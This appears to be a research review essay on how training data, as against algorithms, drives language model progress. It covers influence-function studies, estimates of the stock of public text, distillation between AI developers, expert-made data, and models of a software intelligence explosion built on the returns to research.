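### Why rare doesn't mean impossible

These results don't show that a model can't handle a concept missing from its corpus. The fitted formula uses the logarithm of the number of examples, which is minus infinity at zero, so it gives no sensible value for a concept with no examples. The studies also mostly measured concepts that occur at least a few times.

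Frequency also correlates with other things that make a concept easier. Common numbers appear in more multiplication tables, common objects look more alike across photographs, and popular subjects have clearer explanations. Researchers can't tell whether the count itself matters or something correlated with it unless they remove documents and retrain, as Kandpal's group did. GPT-J also had to answer immediately, whereas a model that writes out intermediate steps can reduce an unfamiliar multiplication to familiar ones.

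The counts also depend on what a concept is called. A search for "Turing machine" would find nothing in text from before 1931, even though many texts described mechanical calculators, formal logic and step-by-step procedures, from which one might build the idea. This affects a test that Levine and colleagues propose, of whether talkie can arrive at later inventions such as the one in Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent. Engineers had been writing about helicopters since the nineteenth century, so success would show less than it seems to.

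### Documents that show how to do it

Researchers can also estimate which documents a model relied on for a particular answer, rather than counting words. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used influence functions, which estimate how a model's probability for an answer would change if a given document had counted for slightly more in training. They applied them to two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and to 2.5 billion tokens of the models' pretraining documents.

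For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and each question depended on its own set of documents. The reasoning questions were simple mathematical tasks, such as finding the slope of a line through two points. A document that helped with one slope problem tended to help with others that used different numbers. The most influential documents for reasoning questions seldom contained the answer, but tended to show a procedure for finding it, in formulas or in code.

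This conflicts with the simplest reading of Razeghi's results, that models do arithmetic by remembering sums. Both studies can be right, because a model may learn a procedure and still carry it out less reliably with numbers that were rare in its training data. Ruis and colleagues' evidence is also limited, because influence functions are approximations and the tasks were easy. The documents were a small sample of the full corpora, so the rest could have contained a page with the exact answer.

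### Facts, methods and concepts

"Models depend on their training data" can mean that a model needs the relevant facts, that it needs examples of the method, or that it needs the concept itself. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

The claim about facts is well supported, at least for what Kalai and Vempala call arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out. Systematic facts, by contrast, follow from rules. A book's publication date is arbitrary, whereas a model can tell that 2.3 is less than 8.8 without having read it. Kandpal's retraining experiment, the influential documents for factual questions, and the near-total ignorance of later events in talkie and TypewriterLM all support the claim. But arbitrary facts don't have to come from the pretraining corpus, since a search system can supply a missing one when someone asks the question.

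There is decent evidence that models need examples of a method. The study by Ruis's group supports this directly. The twins' similar numeracy results are consistent with it, since people were printing worked sums long before 1931. So is the large effect that practice on mathematics problems had on the older models Dominguez-Olmedo's group tested. None of this shows how many examples are enough, or that pretraining must provide them. The model talkie seems to have learned about as much from ricdomolm's records of software repair as its modern twin did.

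The claim about concepts would limit models the most if true, and it has the least support. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026), a theoretical paper, states it in its strongest form: a model's knowledge is "strictly confined" to a boundary determined by its training data. The paper defines the reach of the data as the set of inputs and outputs with non-zero probability in the training set. If that means only the training examples themselves, any correct answer to a new sum disproves the claim. If it also includes whatever is sufficiently close to the examples, the claim depends on how close that must be, which has to be tested experimentally.

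The experiments so far are too weak to show how far a model's ability depends on the concepts in its corpus. talkie's one-line programs show that a model can make some use of a notation it first met in the prompt, but not that it can do much more with it. *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) tested something closer to a scientific revolution, using a model with 110 million parameters whose only astronomy came from texts that put the Earth at the centre of the universe. The model sometimes produced fragments about the Earth moving, but the study doesn't claim that it reasoned its way to a Sun-centred system. Further training on the Earth-centred texts slightly reduced its share of Earth-centred statements, from 3.3% to 1.9%. The model was so small that it struggled to write coherently about anything, so its failure is weak evidence about larger models. Demis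 Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test: whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity as Einstein did in 1915. A convincing pass would require a far cleaner corpus than anyone has built.

The discoveries in Uzunoglu's experiments were new combinations of familiar elements and DNA bases, which models can clearly produce. Some recent results in mathematics go well beyond such combinations. As Uzunoglu and colleagues note, frontier models contributed in 2026 to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about when polynomial maps can be inverted, and no earlier corpus could have contained it. The result shows that AI systems can go beyond what is written in their training text, but it doesn't show how much of that ability came from pretraining, from later training or from searching through many attempts.

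## What the split implies for forecasts of AI progress

If better data has driven most pretraining progress, forecasts that credit better algorithms may be wrong. Text can run out, rivals can copy it, and some of the most useful examples have to come from human experts. It is also unclear whether AI systems that took over AI research could keep improving the data they learn from. Knowing data's share of past progress doesn't settle any of these questions, because each also depends on something else, usually something nobody has measured well.

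### Running out of text

Patel and Han describe the curation of web text as "consumption of a finite stock". They write that the main driver of pretraining progress will stall if synthetic data can't extend that stock, although they have no particular reason to expect it to stall.

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of the stock, about 300 trillion tokens of public text written by people. Epoch AI's summary gives a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. The estimate covers only text good enough for training and allows for some repetition. If the trends of 2024 continued, language models would use all of it between 2026 and 2032, or sooner if developers trained small models for much longer than usual. No newer estimate seems to have replaced this one.

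How soon the text runs out depends as much on the size of the models as on the stock. By the 6ND rule, a run that processes D tokens at r tokens per parameter takes 6D²/r FLOPs. The largest run that each stock could supply is therefore:

| Tokens per parameter | Stock of 100 trillion | Stock of 300 trillion | Stock of 1,000 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3e27 | 2.7e28 | 3e29 |
| 200 | 3e26 | 2.7e27 | 3e28 |
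| 2,000 | 3e25 | 2.7e26 | 3e27 |

Published estimates for the largest runs so far are between 5e26 and 1e27 FLOPs. At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens could supply a run 27 times the higher estimate, which is about two years away if compute grows 5-fold a year. But Patel and Han say frontier models are trained at up to 100 times the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters. At 2,000 tokens per parameter, a run of 2.7e26 FLOPs would already use all 300 trillion tokens. So the data shortage may have begun, or it may be more than three years away.

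Patel and Han's 12-fold gain came from choosing better pages, not more of them, so a shortage of text wouldn't directly end that kind of progress. But filters have improved only slightly since DCLM, which suggests that this source of progress may be running out too.

The usual reply is that AI companies now make new data instead of looking for it. According to Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), the limited supply of good internet text held progress back in 2025, but new techniques such as reinforcement learning kept up the overall pace. Reinforcement learning can itself produce data when a model tries a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and the model learns from the attempts that worked. Patel and Han say that reinforcement learning has produced so many recent gains that the pace of pretraining is no longer the most important question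 for AI progress overall.

As a rough calculation, suppose that data progress stopped completely while compute kept growing 5-fold a year, and that data accounts for 72% of software progress, as in the Shapley split of Patel and Han's results. If software progress is 1.57-fold a year, the rate they measured, the combined growth of compute and efficiency would slow by about 16% on a logarithmic scale. If it is 10-fold a year, as Anson Ho guesses, the slowdown would be about 42%. A large data share therefore implies a large slowdown only if software progress is fast, and its rate is very uncertain.

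It is also unknown how well synthetic text can replace human text in large training runs. Niklaus's group showed that rewritten pages can be better training data than the originals, but mostly in models with 1.2 billion parameters. Patel and Han suggest a simple test that would expand a small, excellent corpus with synthetic text and compare the results with those from repeating the corpus.

### Copying data from the leaders

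In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, a June 2026 essay, Patel argues that trailing AI developers catch up quickly because data drives progress. A rival can collect a model's outputs through its public API and train on them, but it can't get the model's learning rates, training tricks or small architecture changes that way. If those drove most progress, Patel reasons, catching up would be harder than it is.

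Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap is longer on some tasks, such as cybersecurity, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts it at six to seven months. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten. *Are open models catching up*, an August 2026 analysis by SemiAnalysis, reports that the time open models need to catch up halves with each generation.

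But recipes spread quickly too. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how researchers change jobs, talk to each other and rebuild methods from public hints. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several companies had reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. Followers can also get the data gains that Patel and Han measured without distillation, because all the corpora in that experiment are public.

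Evidence from leaderboards doesn't clearly favour copying either. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) reports that developers improve most in the areas where they lag. If they did this by training on a stronger rival's outputs, one might expect them to improve more when the rival is further ahead. After accounting for how good each developer's previous model was, the study found no evidence that a stronger rival predicts a better new model. The study is observational, so it can't identify why developers catch up.

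In early 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher, examined the figures in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* DeepSeek accounted for about 150,000 exchanges, too few to matter much. Moonshot and MiniMax had 3.4 million and 13 million, which Lambert estimates at 150 to 400 billion tokens. That is enough to noticeably improve the later stages of training, but he doubts it was crucial. Using such data well is itself a research problem, and outputs from a good teacher model sometimes make the student model worse.

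How much compute distillation saves depends heavily on the test. When DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5 models on the outputs of its R1 reasoning model, these "student" models needed several times less pretraining compute to reach a given score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On MATH, the saving was several orders of magnitude. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that the saving across a broad range of abilities is several-fold but less than tenfold. Small students also score much lower than R1. On AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%, its 32-billion-parameter student 72.6% and its 1.5-billion-parameter student 28.9%.

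Millidge, whose essay did much to popularise the case for data progress, also rejects the distillation explanation. Millidge (2026) says in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that copied reasoning mainly helps a model start solving hard problems. The large gains come afterwards, when the model learns from its own attempts. Another model's attempts are a poor substitute then, because they don't show what the model's own habits lead to. DeepSeek trained one version of its reasoning model without copied examples, although that version worked less well.

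According to Millidge, American companies also distil, but from human experts, whom they pay to write down their reasoning. Chinese companies train on the outputs of the resulting models because this is much cheaper. If Chinese companies lost access to those models, they could hire experts in China instead. So data could be a major driver of progress even if distillation isn't essential for catching up.

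Patel's inference depends on how much longer the lag would be if followers couldn't train on their rivals' outputs, and nobody knows that. Millidge points to a recent Microsoft model that learned to reason without copied examples, but doubts that Microsoft removed every trace of other models' reasoning from its corpus.

### Expert-made data and human-level AI

In the 2025 essay on data progress, Millidge argues that relying on experts for training data is a reason to expect human-level AI slightly later. Millidge compares the practice to expert systems, an earlier kind of AI in which developers wrote specialists' reasoning into programs. Now specialists write many examples and a model imitates them. If a system needs this much help with each skill, Millidge reasons, it still lacks the core ability to learn that human-level AI requires. Covering every human skill this way would be extremely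 expensive and take a very long time, and it seems unlikely to lead suddenly to superintelligence.

Patel illustrates the same weakness with numbers. Someone who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in roughly 200 million tokens by adulthood. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, up to about a million times as many. Larger models learn more from each token, but the loss formula from Hoffmann's group suggests that size alone can't account for the difference. At 20 tokens per parameter, the loss due to finite model size and the loss due to finite text are about equal. An infinitely large model would remove the first, so the second could double without raising the total. With an exponent of 0.35, that doubling would cut the text needed by a factor of 2^(1/0.35), or about 7. Patel gets about 10 from slightly different constants.

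One reader replied to Patel that loss is an unfair measure, because people would do far worse than language models at predicting the next token. The reader added that models can learn quickly from material in a prompt, perhaps faster than people. Patel also accepts that inefficient learning needn't prevent a model from being useful. A developer pays for the training once and spreads the cost over billions of conversations, whereas each person has to learn separately.

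In the comments on Millidge's essay, a reader proposed the opposite hypothesis. AI companies have built a pipeline that finds valuable skills their models lack, creates training material for those skills and includes it in the next large run. This could continue until AI had automated most jobs, perhaps within a decade or so, even if the models still learned much less efficiently than people. The reader gave two main reasons why it might speed up:

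- AI systems already do some of the programming in the pipeline, so the pipeline itself is becoming automated.
- Models improve at some tasks they never practised. Claude got better at playing Pokémon, for instance, apparently without training on it. If this kind of transfer grows, each new skill will need less training than the last.

The reader wasn't sure which hypothesis was right and said it would help to know how much it would cost to give every major job the treatment that mathematics and programming have had, how fast that cost is falling, and whether training on more varied tasks makes models better at tasks they haven't seen. Companies reveal too little about their training data for outsiders to answer the last question with confidence. Greenblatt, who gives expert labels less weight than Millidge does, also relies on signs of transfer between fields rather than a measurement of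 it.

The cost is just as unclear. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, looked for evidence on how fast AI companies' data is growing and found only "minimal existing estimates" of what the companies spend on it. Forethought roughly estimates that 1,000 people in a job could produce about 300 years of recorded experience by recording their screens and surroundings for four months. But Forethought assumes that AI will by then learn as efficiently as people do, the ability Millidge thinks is missing.

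### AI that improves its own training

A software intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems do AI research, their discoveries make them better or more numerous, and progress keeps accelerating without more chips or human researchers. Many forecasts of it use a number called the returns to software research, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. For example, r is 2 if doubling the effort quadruples efficiency.

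The threshold is 1, because efficiency also determines how much research the AI systems can do. Let R be the total research effort so far. Efficiency is then proportional to R^r, and on a fixed number of chips the rate of new research is

rate = k × R^r

where k is a constant. Each doubling of R takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. If r is 1.2, every doubling takes 13% less time than the last, and progress accelerates. If r is 0.8, every doubling takes 15% longer, and the process fizzles out.

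Researchers estimate r by dividing past growth in efficiency by past growth in research effort. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) estimates that efficiency grew by 0.92 a year and research effort by 0.86, both in natural logarithms, which gives an r of 1.07 with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Other estimates include 0.83 from computer chess and 1.89 from language models. In Tadepalli's model, an explosion also requires AI to take over new research tasks quickly enough. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations, though Tadepalli warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion. The rate of efficiency progress was the largest source of uncertainty. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress had an explosion, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth.

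Cunningham and colleagues instead ask how much more productive AI research becomes when models improve. They calculate that a one-point rise on Epoch AI's capabilities index would have to increase research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has increased it by 9% since coding agents appeared, which is below the threshold but rising.

The share of past efficiency gains that came from better data affects how well those gains predict future ones. Forethought admits that many forecasts, including its own, will be too aggressive if much of the past progress came from better data and further gains of that kind become harder to find.

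Forethought gives a reason why improving training data might get harder. It defines a human-quality ceiling as roughly the best data that developers can easily get from human experts or from things people have built. Examples near the ceiling include a recording of an expert designing an experiment and an exercise in which a model has to rebuild a complex real program. Filtering removes text far below the ceiling, and rewriting adds text close to it. Once AI systems are better researchers than people, neither method is enough. The systems then have to create examples better than any that exist, for instance by thinking about each one for a long time. Forethought thinks this is possible, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it, but it takes more work than filtering or rewriting.

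The other obstacle is what Forethought calls the paradigm tax. Models learn how transformers work from the original paper and from millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs that use them. If AI systems invent a successor to the transformer, no such collection will exist for it, and they may understand their own invention less well than human researchers understand today's methods. Developers could have AI write the missing tutorials, or find training methods that need fewer examples. The size of the tax depends on how well models can use concepts missing from their training data. Researchers have barely begun to measure this ability in experiments on models trained only on old text.

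Forethought expects both obstacles to delay progress rather than stop it. A process in which each step is faster than the last still accelerates if every step takes 50% longer. In the equation above, the obstacles lower k but leave r unchanged. Forethought would be surprised if they more than doubled the length of an explosion. It also expects the amount of data to be sufficient, because better software needs less of it and researchers can use the same text in many experiments.

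The weak point of this argument is the claim that the obstacles leave r unchanged. Suppose r is 1.89 and data accounts for 72% of efficiency progress. If the returns from data fell permanently by half, and researchers gained nothing by moving their effort to recipes, r would fall to about 1.2. If those returns disappeared, r would be about 0.5 and there would be no explosion. Forethought's best evidence against a large effect is that data in many fields has already been approaching the human ceiling, possibly without slowing progress there. But Forethought calls this only plausible, and nobody has measured the returns from data above the ceiling.

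Greenblatt thinks automated researchers might be especially good at improving data. Patel and Han report Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements to corpora are easy to test by training models on different data and comparing the results. AI systems could run many such tests, so data might improve much faster. The DCLM results support this, since small models ranked corpora much as larger ones did. But the best filter becomes looser as compute grows, so researchers relying on many small tests could still choose the wrong corpus for a frontier model.

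The strongest objection concerns compute. Part of the measured progress may come from scale-dependent gains, which need ever larger training runs, and the supply of chips would hardly grow during a software explosion. Forethought suggests that algorithmic progress might then be half as fast, halving r. An r of 1.07 would fall to about 0.54 and one of 1.89 to about 0.95, both below the threshold. Forethought says this could very plausibly block an explosion, but it attributes the problem to a shortage of compute, not data.

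A large data share could weaken that worry. In the Epoch AI post, Ho suggests that gains from better data may depend less on the size of the training run, so AI systems might achieve an explosion just by building better environments for reinforcement learning. But data gains could depend on scale too, and Ho ended up thinking an explosion less likely than before. It is still unknown how much of r would remain if training compute were fixed and human experts gave no help. Patel and Han propose repeating their experiment in larger runs to see whether the gains from data or from recipes depend more on scale, which would provide part of the answer.
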